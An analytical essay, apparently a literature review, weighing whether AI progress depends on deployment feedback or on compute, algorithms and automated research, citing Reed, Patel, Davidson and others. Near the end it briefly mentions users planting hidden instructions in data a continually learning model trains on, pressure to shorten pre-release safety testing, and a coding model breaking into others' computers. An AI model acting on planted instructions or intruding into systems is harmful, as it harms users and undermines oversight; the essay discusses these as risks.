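Reed starts by pointing out that AI systems have uneven abilities. He describes a model that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet could not come close to practising law and kept losing at noughts and crosses. He takes this as a sign that a model's skills depend on its training data. He quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who recalls getting "bundles of capabilities" each time models grew, whereas developers now have to work for each capability separately.

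In support of this, Patel notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers buy RL environments which teach models to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. A developer would not need to teach its models Excel in advance if it expected them to learn on the job, or if it only wanted an automated AI researcher. He concludes that developers expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

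A simpler explanation for the spending is that customers will pay for a model that can use Excel today. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach a common tool once, during training, instead of once per customer. But he replies that most jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular company, which no developer can teach in advance. He may be right about jobs, but we can learn little from that about how far training on spreadsheets carries over to other work.

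Reed's main evidence on whether RL generalises is that AI companies have trained heavily with it for over a year without showing that it generalises well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared RL to the early days of pretraining when Patel pressed him on this, saying that models began to generalise then after training on a wide enough range of text. Reed finds the comparison weak, but he concedes in a footnote that Mechanize, whose account of building environments he relies on, seems to share Amodei's view. The experiment by Jin and colleagues also counts against a strict version of the premise, since training on corrected maths improved a model's answers to science questions.

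It is easier to defend the weaker claim that practice helps more with similar tasks than with different ones. But Reed's argument also requires medicine and management to be too different from anything a model can practise in a data centre.

### Writing about work and records of work

The web has a great deal of text about most occupations, but according to Reed, it is mostly description, commentary and advice, and seldom a record of the steps someone took to do the job. Programming is the main exception because the text of a program is the work itself. He compares the way models are trained for other jobs today to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion, but its training rewarded advice that looks good, which is poor preparation for winning.

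He asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed but AI companies had their present staff and computing power. He guesses that progress would have been very painful and would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most kinds of work are now where programming would have been without the internet. For example, he is fairly confident that no AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

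This is why Reed expects little from better sample efficiency. A learner that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing without examples. He also doubts that the industry has improved sample efficiency much, and cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the apparent gain to better data.

"No examples" is an exaggeration for most jobs. A trainee accountant starts with textbooks and lectures, which are nearly all description, and becomes useful after a modest amount of practice. A model that learned as well from descriptions would need far fewer records of the work itself, so sample efficiency would matter a great deal.

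A more serious problem for Reed is that a developer can pay for records without deploying anything. Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes the companies that do this. They advertise for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and consultants who write template market research. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts and that the business earns billions of dollars a year. These experts need not have been customers of the AI developer.

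Reed anticipates part of this objection. He imagines Anthropic building factories and hiring workers who wear cameras and motion sensors, and says this would still tie progress to the slow and expensive real economy. It might, but a shortage of money and experts' time would then limit progress, rather than a shortage of users.

Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher whom Reed credits with several of these ideas, suggests that developers might still need users because the mix of tasks in the economy may change as AI takes some of them over. Recordings made in advance would then go out of date, and a developer would discover the next useful task only by deploying a model on the current ones. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly it happens. If a job takes ten years to change much, a developer has plenty of time to record it.

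The chess comparison can also be used against Reed's argument. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no records of human games. Commentary would have taught it little, but it didn't need the game records either, because it could practice in a perfect simulator. Reed therefore has to show that developers can't simulate other work in the same way.

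### Whether simulation can replace use

A simulated task needs a score, and the people or programs that design the score may not know what success looks like. Reed notes that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected almost half of the code that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. He expects a wider gap between scores and real success in fields that AI researchers understand less well than code. Suppose an automated researcher is testing whether a new algorithm makes a model better at winning the American presidency. If it can only use simulated elections, it will select algorithms that do well in those, and they may not help in real ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, from which Reed's essay takes its title, and which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

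But a developer can check a simulator against reality without deploying a model across the economy. It could run ten real restaurants, compare their results with the simulated ones, and correct the simulator where they differ. The number of restaurants it needs would depend on how quickly the model finds new flaws in the scoring. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments appear in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, makes a related point about models that judge their own work. He agrees that their judgements hold up less well than people's when the model optimises against them, but he thinks the difference is one of degree and is shrinking.

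Reed's other argument against simulation is more ambitious and comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, though he says he isn't sure he fully understands it. People reveal what they want by what they buy and refuse to buy, and that information does not exist until they face the choice. If so, even an unlimited intelligence could not simulate a market from inside a data centre, because the inputs it needs are created only when the market operates.

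He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing his strategy, and it is useless within five minutes of play. He expects the same to happen to the plans of a superintelligence that has just left its data centre.

The example doesn't quite show this. Reed's opponents couldn't foresee the game either, and one of them presumably won by adapting better during play. A model that adapted equally well within a session could enter an unfamiliar market without having trained on it, as the founders of new companies often do. It may still be possible to practise running a business beforehand, even though markets generate facts that nobody can know in advance, such as whether customers will like a product. Pilots, for example, learn a good deal in simulators that can't predict the weather on their next flight.

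Reed considers a version of this reply, in which automated researchers invent an excellent method of continual learning and the resulting model learns everything else soon after release. He doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers that learning methods carry over between fields much better than trained models do. Programming, mathematics, games and the laboratory's own operations may also be diverse enough to test a learning method fairly.

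Reed concludes that an isolated laboratory would raise its scores and improve little else. This is too strong, because he makes exceptions for coding and some office work, where the company's own staff would notice if a higher score didn't reflect real improvement. His premises better support the narrower conclusion that an isolated laboratory would improve much faster at the kinds of work it does itself than at other kinds.

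### Patel's replay condition

Patel reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a verifiable task is good for training only if it is also "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. For a coding task, the developer makes a thousand copies of a piece of unfinished software and has an agent try to complete each one. Differences in the results then come from what the agents did, so the training program can identify which actions helped.

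| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can the developer replay it thousands of times? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, with automatic tests | Yes |
| Buying an item on a live shopping site | Yes | Only on a copy of the site |
| Winning a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Building a profitable business | Yes, after years | No |

Patel uses the condition to explain why progress in computer use, where an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, has been slower than in coding and maths. The results of computer-use tasks are easy to check, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers have to build copies of websites and applications instead, which currently takes a lot of labour.

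Patel gives no scores to show that progress has been slow, such as results from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. When he made a similar complaint in June 2025, Mowshowitz replied that progress seemed rapid and that developers could train on the short steps, such as clicking the right button, which are easy to check. Even if progress has been slow, the difficulty of replaying tasks is only one possible cause, and Patel names two others. Models see much less good visual data than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

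Patel expects the difficulty to go away once coding agents can build accurate copies of applications on their own. Computer use would then improve through computing power and better programming, without needing more users. His argument for deployment is based on the last two rows of the table. An agent can't fight the same lawsuit a thousand times, and a developer that waits three years for a verdict learns from only one attempt.

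Patel thinks it is an open empirical question whether training on replayable tasks will also prepare models for court or for business. Amodei has remarked that models may do worse with long inputs if they trained on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that the training won't carry over, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

### How much data would a larger model save?

A model that needed only a few examples could learn from a single lawsuit. Patel thinks today's models need far more. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times.

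Some people expect larger models to close the gap, because larger models learn more from each token. Patel rejects this with a calculation from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The law predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides its computing power between model size and data in the best way, the size term A/N^0.34 comes to 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term B/D^0.28. An infinitely large model would have a size term of zero. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss, so the developer could cut the data by a factor of

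1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. Even an infinite model would therefore need thousands of times more language than a person.

The calculation is sound for pretraining on text with today's methods. It doesn't apply to new methods or to in-context learning, which Patel agrees is far more efficient. He also answers the objection that evolution has already trained the human brain. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, too little to store the weights of a frontier model, and in any case a trained programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language.

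Patel is less convincing when he infers that better data, rather than better methods, has driven recent progress. His evidence is that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. He argues that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers (distillation), and that they can't copy training tricks that way. But a model trained on those answers also benefits from the tricks that improved them. Patel himself had suggested in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that rivals keep up by hiring each other's staff, hearing rumours and reverse engineering.

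A developer can make money despite poor sample efficiency when millions of people want the same task done, because it can spread the cost of very wasteful training over billions of sessions. This is harder for work that differs from one office to the next. Patel includes software engineering in this group, and in the podcast version of the essay he says he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2027 than in 2026.

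### What developers waste, and where Patel and Reed part

Patel estimates in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that 30 to 50 per cent of a developer's computing power goes to running models for users. He says almost none of this work improves the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting classroom case studies but has never had an internship.

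Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic have all trained on some data from their users, so "throwing away" is too strong a description of current practice. Patel says Cursor's system supports his argument, because it learns the same lesson from all of its users. Developers lose the knowledge specific to one workplace, such as who approves a purchase or why the team abandoned last year's design.

Patel and Reed disagree about what is missing. Reed thinks the data don't exist until somebody deploys a model, so even efficient learners would have nothing to learn from until then. Patel thinks the data are already passing through AI developers' computers, but that models can't learn from the small amount each workplace supplies. Each may be right about different work. Many software teams already use AI agents, so Patel's explanation fits there, and an AI developer would gain most from a better learning method.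 Reed's explanation fits politics better, because few if any agents are running election campaigns and a developer would first have to persuade a candidate to use the product.

Greenblatt doubts both diagnoses for much of today's work. In 2025, he thought something other than learning on the job limited models at most useful tasks. In software engineering, he thought they were typically bad at acting as agents, or simply confused. Models have improved a lot since then, so his examples may be out of date, but any test of the feedback theory still has to rule out the alternative he raises.

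### A "broadly deployed intelligence explosion"

Patel claims that deployment could speed up progress. In June 2025, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicted that once AI could learn continually as people do, there might be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if algorithms stopped improving. Copies of a model would work in thousands of different jobs, and the developer would combine what they learned, perhaps by merging it into one set of weights. A surgeon can't transfer her skill to a colleague this directly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adds Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might learn on the job and periodically bring their lessons back to a central model.

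He doesn't expect this to grow without limit. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. He also expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years and to arrive in steps that competitors would copy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with much of Patel's 2025 essay but expected the learning breakthrough sooner. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Kokotajlo argues that automated programmers would speed up AI research, so an advance that seems due in 2032 would come years earlier. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how to create that ability. But researchers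 regularly invent machines that do things the researchers can't, so the inability alone is a poor reason to rule it out.

An unsigned comment on Patel's December essay argues that a large group of AI agents might run the whole process of collecting data, finding weaknesses, building practice environments and retraining. The group could need a thousand times more examples than a person and still learn a job faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be gathering them. The commenter accepts that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies to a thousand different wars. On this account, broad deployment makes up for poor sample efficiency only in jobs common enough for many copies to do at once.

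### Sutskever, Karpathy and Bradley

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares part of this view. He agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In their November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His position is closer to Patel's than to Reed's because it attributes the problem to how models learn.

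Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving, speaks of a "decade of agents" in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He points to models' cognitive deficits and discusses why self-driving took so long. Engineers count reliability in "nines", so a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has two. Each further nine can take a lot of work because failures become rarer. To see 100 failures, a developer needs about 1,000 attempts at 90 per cent reliability, 10,000 at 99 per cent and 100,000 at 99.9 per cent. If the developer learns from failures, each nine requires ten times as much use as the last, unless its engineers can construct the rare cases themselves.

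Reed quotes Bradley, who rejects the picture of an AI laboratory as a sealed box in which a system can improve "with no outside dependencies". Forethought adopts Bradley's classification of data shortages, in which a developer may lack quantity (more data of a kind it already has), quality (better examples of the same skills) or coverage (examples of skills missing from its data). Reed's argument is about coverage, which is why trillions of tokens don't impress him and why he can accept rapid progress in programming, where coverage is good.

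### What the view predicts

If deployment sets the pace, takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems) should be slower and more visible than the data-centre forecasts suggest. Reed expects slow work finding customers and collecting data, one sector at a time. Some of that delay would be hard to shorten by spending more, because a company can open a thousand shops at once but can't hold the next four elections this year. He still thinks it almost certain that the world will look nothing like normal in 50 years. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel imagines agents in late 2027 that work beside people for a week at a time and keep what they learned if the user approves. Most improvement would then come after release. This bottleneck would delay rapid progress, and its speed would then depend on how many people used the models.

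Organisations with records of real work would gain bargaining power. Reed thinks they underestimate this power, and he singles out Europe for its long experience of science and industry. AI companies might respond by entering industries and generating the data themselves. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel expects these companies to subsidise customers who share their sessions and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse. A hospital group with unique records could hold out for a high price, but one of fifty similar accounting firms probably couldn't, since the developer needs only a few of them to agree.

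Competition between developers might also become less even. In December 2025, Patel expected no developer to pull far ahead, because rivals had always copied each other's advances. By August he predicted that the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn from it and extend its lead. These forecasts are compatible only if rivals can copy the method of learning but not the experience. He has also argued that rivals can distil a model's skills from its answers. If so, the leader would lose much of its advantage.

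Continual learning would give developers a strong reason to release models sooner. Patel says Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, and that under continual learning such a delay would lose four months of lessons from public use. A rival with a slightly worse model could overtake by releasing it first. This would create commercial pressure to shorten the period before release, when developers now test models for dangers.

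Reed also thinks AI policy's growing attention to internal deployment and automated AI research may be misplaced, since a laboratory can't reach general superintelligence by working only internally. Even if he is right, a system could do serious damage with much narrower skills. A model that was superb at programming and mediocre at everything else might break into other companies' computers, and programming is the field in which Reed agrees a laboratory can make progress on its own.

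Patel objects to rules that require safety checks between training and release. If a developer updates a model every day from millions of sessions, he argues, training and release are no longer clearly separate, and monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense. Users might also plant hidden instructions in the data the model learns from, long after it passed its first test. These are good reasons to keep inspecting a model after release, but weaker reasons to drop the first check, because a model that is dangerous on its first day could do a lot of harm before a quarterly inspection.

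## Why do others expect progress mainly from scale and better algorithms?

Many researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly even if developers learn little from users, but they give different reasons. Some think computing power drives nearly all progress. Others expect AI systems to take over AI research, or expect practice on automatically scored tasks to carry over to ordinary jobs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects a laboratory to discover a far more efficient way of learning, after which a model would need only a little real-world experience. A person can hold several of these views at once, but any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

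### Computing power

The case for compute starts from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. One of them is the Chinchilla law, which Patel used to estimate how much data a larger model would save:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is again the model's number of weights and D its number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Multiplying the weights by ten cuts A/N^0.34 by 54 per cent, and multiplying the tokens by ten cuts B/D^0.28 by 48 per cent. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so doing both takes a hundred times the compute. Progress of this kind is fairly predictable, but each further halving of the two terms takes roughly another hundredfold increase in compute.

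The formula doesn't include where the tokens came from, so a customer's complaint counts as much as a passage of the same length in an old textbook.

A lower loss doesn't tell anyone what work a model can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, therefore connect compute to the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and further improvements may get harder to find. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same steady rate, then

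growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to extra training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and λ/β measures how much faster algorithms improve when compute for experiments grows faster. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89. If a developer quadrupled its compute every year, its horizon would grow about 3.4 times a year, going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones in a little over four years. If it only doubled its compute every year, the horizon would grow 1.85 times a year and the same advance would take more than eight years.

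Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant γ on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, and a single slope accounted for 91 per cent of the variation within the series. The smaller and larger Llama models learned from the same body of text, so their horizons grew without any extra data, let alone extra feedback from users. But the gains levelled off among the largest models. Correcting for the fact that Llama's data had not grown with its size straightened the line and raised the figure to 95 per cent, which suggests that compute does less when data stay fixed.

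From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled every seven months. If that trend continued, models would reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. But OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, models would reach the 50 per cent rate in 2033, and they would reach an 80 per cent rate seven years later than the trend implies.

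The strongest reason to doubt these dates is that Whitfill and colleagues assume, as they openly state, that AI labour plays no part in research. Their model therefore stops working once AI systems can speed up research by themselves. In a report quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR has since concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Both observations could be correct, because spending on compute also covers experiments and internal agents.

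The model has no term for feedback from users either. OpenAI went from no ChatGPT users to hundreds of millions while its compute was growing, so any help from those users would show up in the formula as a benefit of compute. Nobody has added feedback to the model, though an appendix adds human researchers. This makes little difference, as halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

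### AI systems that do the research

If AI systems can do AI research, progress may no longer depend on buying more chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a software feedback loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms used to build their successors, and those successors improve the algorithms further. At the rates they cite, more efficient models and additional chips would also let developers run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while the world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

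The loop may not sustain itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the 1959 Xerox 914 photocopier, which must have saved Xerox's engineers some time designing the next photocopier. It did not set off an explosion in photocopier technology, because each improvement gave the engineers too little help with the next one. Software progress sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, over many doublings.

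A simple calculation shows how much this condition matters. Suppose compute stays fixed, research goes twice as fast when the software is twice as good, and the first doubling of software performance takes a year. The left column of the table shows how many times performance doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

| Doublings of performance per doubling of research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
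|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the bottom row, the intervals shrink so fast that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into three and a half years, and some other limit would have to stop the process. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this limit is far away. They estimate that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, based on the computation a human brain has done by adulthood. Past studies of several kinds of software found that doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a self-sustaining loop is about as likely as not.

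Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and their condition multiplies three numbers:

(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

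They set the return on research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. The effect of capability on research productivity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

There is little evidence on how much engineers' productivity rises as models improve. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A self-sustaining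 loop would have needed a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger (*Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*). A smaller productivity gain would bring the two estimates closer together. METR found that technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and if gains at Anthropic were the same, each ECI point would add only 2 to 4 per cent. But an average since early 2025 may understate how much AI helps research now. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

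Their appendix contains what seems to me the most serious difficulty for a loop that runs on software alone.

In an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues set capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the developer gets more compute. The real relationship is surely less rigid, but they cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithmic improvements have helped mainly at large scale.

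People who build models have a more practical objection. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them in September why superintelligence might still not have arrived by 2036. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said that a model can write far more code than a person without making its user 100 times as productive. The work gets held up wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself. He has seen a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after about a month of use. He said the cycle might continue, and that it was hard to predict how many more times. Even so, he expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in perhaps three or four years, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese summary of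 the discussion by Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦).

Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). According to Noahpinion, he reasons that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from hopeless to excellent within a few years by working very persistently on problems within reach. Patel still maintains that models are less productive because they can't learn as people do. Both beliefs can be true if AI research requires little learning on the job.

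MacAskill and Moorhouse don't include input from users as a separate part of their software feedback loop. They count data among the things that AI systems could improve, and they expect slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Cunningham and colleagues include data as an input to capability, and in one version of their model economic growth supplies more of it. But they treat data from users the same as other data, and they hold data fixed when they calculate the 15 per cent threshold. Their result therefore can't show whether a shortage of feedback would weaken the loop.

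### Practice that carries over to other work

Developers could also do without much feedback if practice on verifiable tasks made models good at work that nobody can score automatically. Schulman described something similar on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He said a developer may have to work hard to teach a weak model a particular skill, whereas a stronger model might do the right thing without any training data for it.

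Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, takes a similar view of companies' private records. According to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he thinks much of this data is valuable only because people spent a long time calling customers, running surveys or working through case studies. He argues that AI can now do that work, so a competitor can recreate the data. He makes an exception for information that customers entrust to a company, such as their investments, but says this helps the company serve them and doesn't teach a model general skills. If McGrew is right, Reed overestimates the bargaining power of organisations with good records. But an AI system that phones customers is already dealing with the real world, so his argument shows at most that a developer could collect such data itself instead of waiting for customers to share theirs.

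RL has worked better than most people in the industry expected a year ago. Zhang summarises some explanations from the researchers in Patel's discussion. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, gives much of the credit to mid-training, an earlier stage in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He says this takes the model about 80 per cent of the way to its final performance. RL then trains the model only on whether its answer was right, whereas training by imitation makes it copy every token of an example, including many that don't matter, which obscures the useful information.

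Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the software company Baseten, says that a model's success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5 per cent to 90 per cent. Averaged over dozens of tasks, these jumps look like steady improvement. He also thinks that skill at tasks of one length carries over to longer ones. None of this requires feedback from users, but it doesn't show that skill carries over from one field to another, such as from programming to nursing.

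Millidge said the bet could fail if AI became "extremely good at everything that people put into a benchmark" or a training environment, but some gap between simulation and reality kept it from being equally useful elsewhere. He thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent in practice, but he gave it as his answer when Patel asked for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not arrive. Reed predicts something similar. To settle the question, someone would have to train a model on one set of tasks and test it on real jobs unlike any of them. Jin and colleagues took a small step in that direction by showing that comments on maths improved answers to science questions, but a computer can check the answers in both subjects.

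Even a model with excellent general skills would have to learn how a particular office works. Supporters of this approach expect in-context learning to be enough. An agent could read the company's old files in its first session, keep notes on its mistakes and consult them later, with no change to its weights. Developers now write much of the software that selects what goes into an agent's context. Prime Intellect, which runs a platform for RL environments, expects models to learn to manage their own context, according to Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. In one design, the material stays in a running Python program, and the model searches it and calls other models to process parts of it. Developers can train this skill on their own documents, because they can easily check whether the model found the right passage.

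Will Brown of Prime Intellect also illustrated the difficulty by asking whether a company would prefer the smartest person in history or someone who had worked there for 30 years. Patel's figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood implies roughly 300 million tokens of language over 30 years. A good search tool might handle that much text, but an agent would have to work at the company long enough to notice things nobody wrote down, such as which supplier always delivers late.

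Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in his 2025 reply to Patel that developers can already update a model's weights during deployment. They could base its rewards on outside feedback and its own judgement of how a task went, much as people learn at work. He thought they mostly didn't bother because the logistics were annoying and the improvement would be small without more research. Cursor has since done this with Composer, and its published gains of 2 to 3 per cent in user satisfaction and retained edits fit his prediction of a small improvement.

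Greenblatt expected developers to get around poor sample efficiency. They could build many environments, spend a lot of compute where feedback was scarce, and use what one model learned to serve millions of people. He thought AI research would probably be fully automated before models could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. However, better methods could bring large returns even if today's methods bring small ones. Greenblatt agrees that a model with human sample efficiency would bring large gains immediately, so he and Patel mainly disagree about whether developers need to wait for such a model.

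### A better way of learning

Davidson expects laboratory research to produce that learning method, Transformer reported in July 2026. In the scenario the article describes, AI systems automate their own research and generate the data and environments for their successors. Within months they find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. The resulting model learns new fields mostly from synthetic data, and the developer needs only a few tasks made by people, or a little real use, to confirm that the algorithm works.

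Davidson argues that such an algorithm is possible because people have one. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. He also expects the ability to learn to transfer even where particular skills do not. A lawyer who retrains as a doctor no longer needs most of her contract law, but she can still use her reading skills to learn medicine.

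The comparison with people is strong evidence that far more efficient learning is possible, but much weaker evidence about how soon anyone will achieve it. The teenager's 20 hours of driving practice come after 16 years of watching things move, often from the passenger seat, and she still has to spend those hours in a car. Surgeons need years of supervised operations, and an AI that learned as efficiently as they do would need them too, though many copies could share the work. Human learning therefore suggests that a developer could manage with far less real experience than today's models use, but how much less depends on the job.

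Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations of computation, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, more than 3,000 times as much. This suggests that if researchers discovered how to make a model learn as well as the best people while using as little computation as a brain, existing chips would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost immediately.

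Reed told Transformer that automated researchers would run short of data before they got that far. AI research includes skills people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating many projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin, and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to add several years.

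Davidson answered that "the market economy will find a way". AI companies do spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses they use around 20 per cent of their compute to generate data. More money would pay for more cameras, but it would do less to shorten a two-year study. If Reed's objection is correct, it would delay Davidson's scenario but not prevent it.

Another objection, which Reed holds, is that automated researchers may be bad at inventing new paradigms. O'Neill gave an example in a discussion that Zhang summarises. DeepMind had hoped to solve intelligence through games, whereas Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill regards this choice as a leap of intuition that no amount of optimising the games approach would have produced. He distinguishes such open-ended science from research with a measurable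 goal, which is easier to automate.

Sample efficiency looks more like a measurable goal. A laboratory can hold back a set of tasks, give each candidate algorithm the same small number of examples, and see which learns most. This is a good reason to think automated researchers could improve it. But if the best algorithm is very different from today's, small improvements to existing ones may never lead to it.

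Even then, as Schulman noted, somebody would have to decide what the model should try to do. He said developers need large post-training teams because people must judge how a model ought to behave in a great many situations. A learning algorithm can't settle whether a bank's customers prefer quick answers or careful ones, so the developer has to ask them, watch them or guess.

### If developers stopped releasing models

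Suppose a developer released nothing to the public for two years but kept its researchers, chips and internal agents. If compute drives progress, the developer might speed up at first, because it could move all the compute that had served users to research. If that was 40 per cent of its total, the middle of Patel's range, research would have two thirds more compute than before. With γ at 0.45 and no change in algorithms, that would lengthen the time horizon by about a quarter.

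Without deployment, the loss of revenue would eventually slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor obstacles to deployment slow the growth of revenue and, in turn, compute. They also note that investors fund most of AI companies' spending, so the slowdown might not come until investors lost patience with a company that had nothing to sell. A self-sustaining software loop would be less vulnerable because it could continue on the developer's existing chips.

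Scores on programming tests would probably keep rising in all of these cases. Reed would expect that too, because he accepts that a laboratory can improve at its own kind of work. The predictions differ on what happens when the developer finally deploys its model in, for example, a hospital pharmacy that has never used AI. If practice on scored tasks carries over, the model should do well there on its first day. If Davidson is right, it might start badly but should improve after a few days' experience. Reed would expect it to struggle for much longer, until the developer had collected a lot of data from similar work.

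## What can the record of past gains tell us about their causes?

A trial like that would take years to run. In the meantime, researchers can look at existing models and estimate how much of the improvement came from growth in training compute. They usually call the rest algorithmic progress. Because this is a residual and not a direct measure of new methods, it also includes better data and anything developers learned from users.

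### How the calculation works

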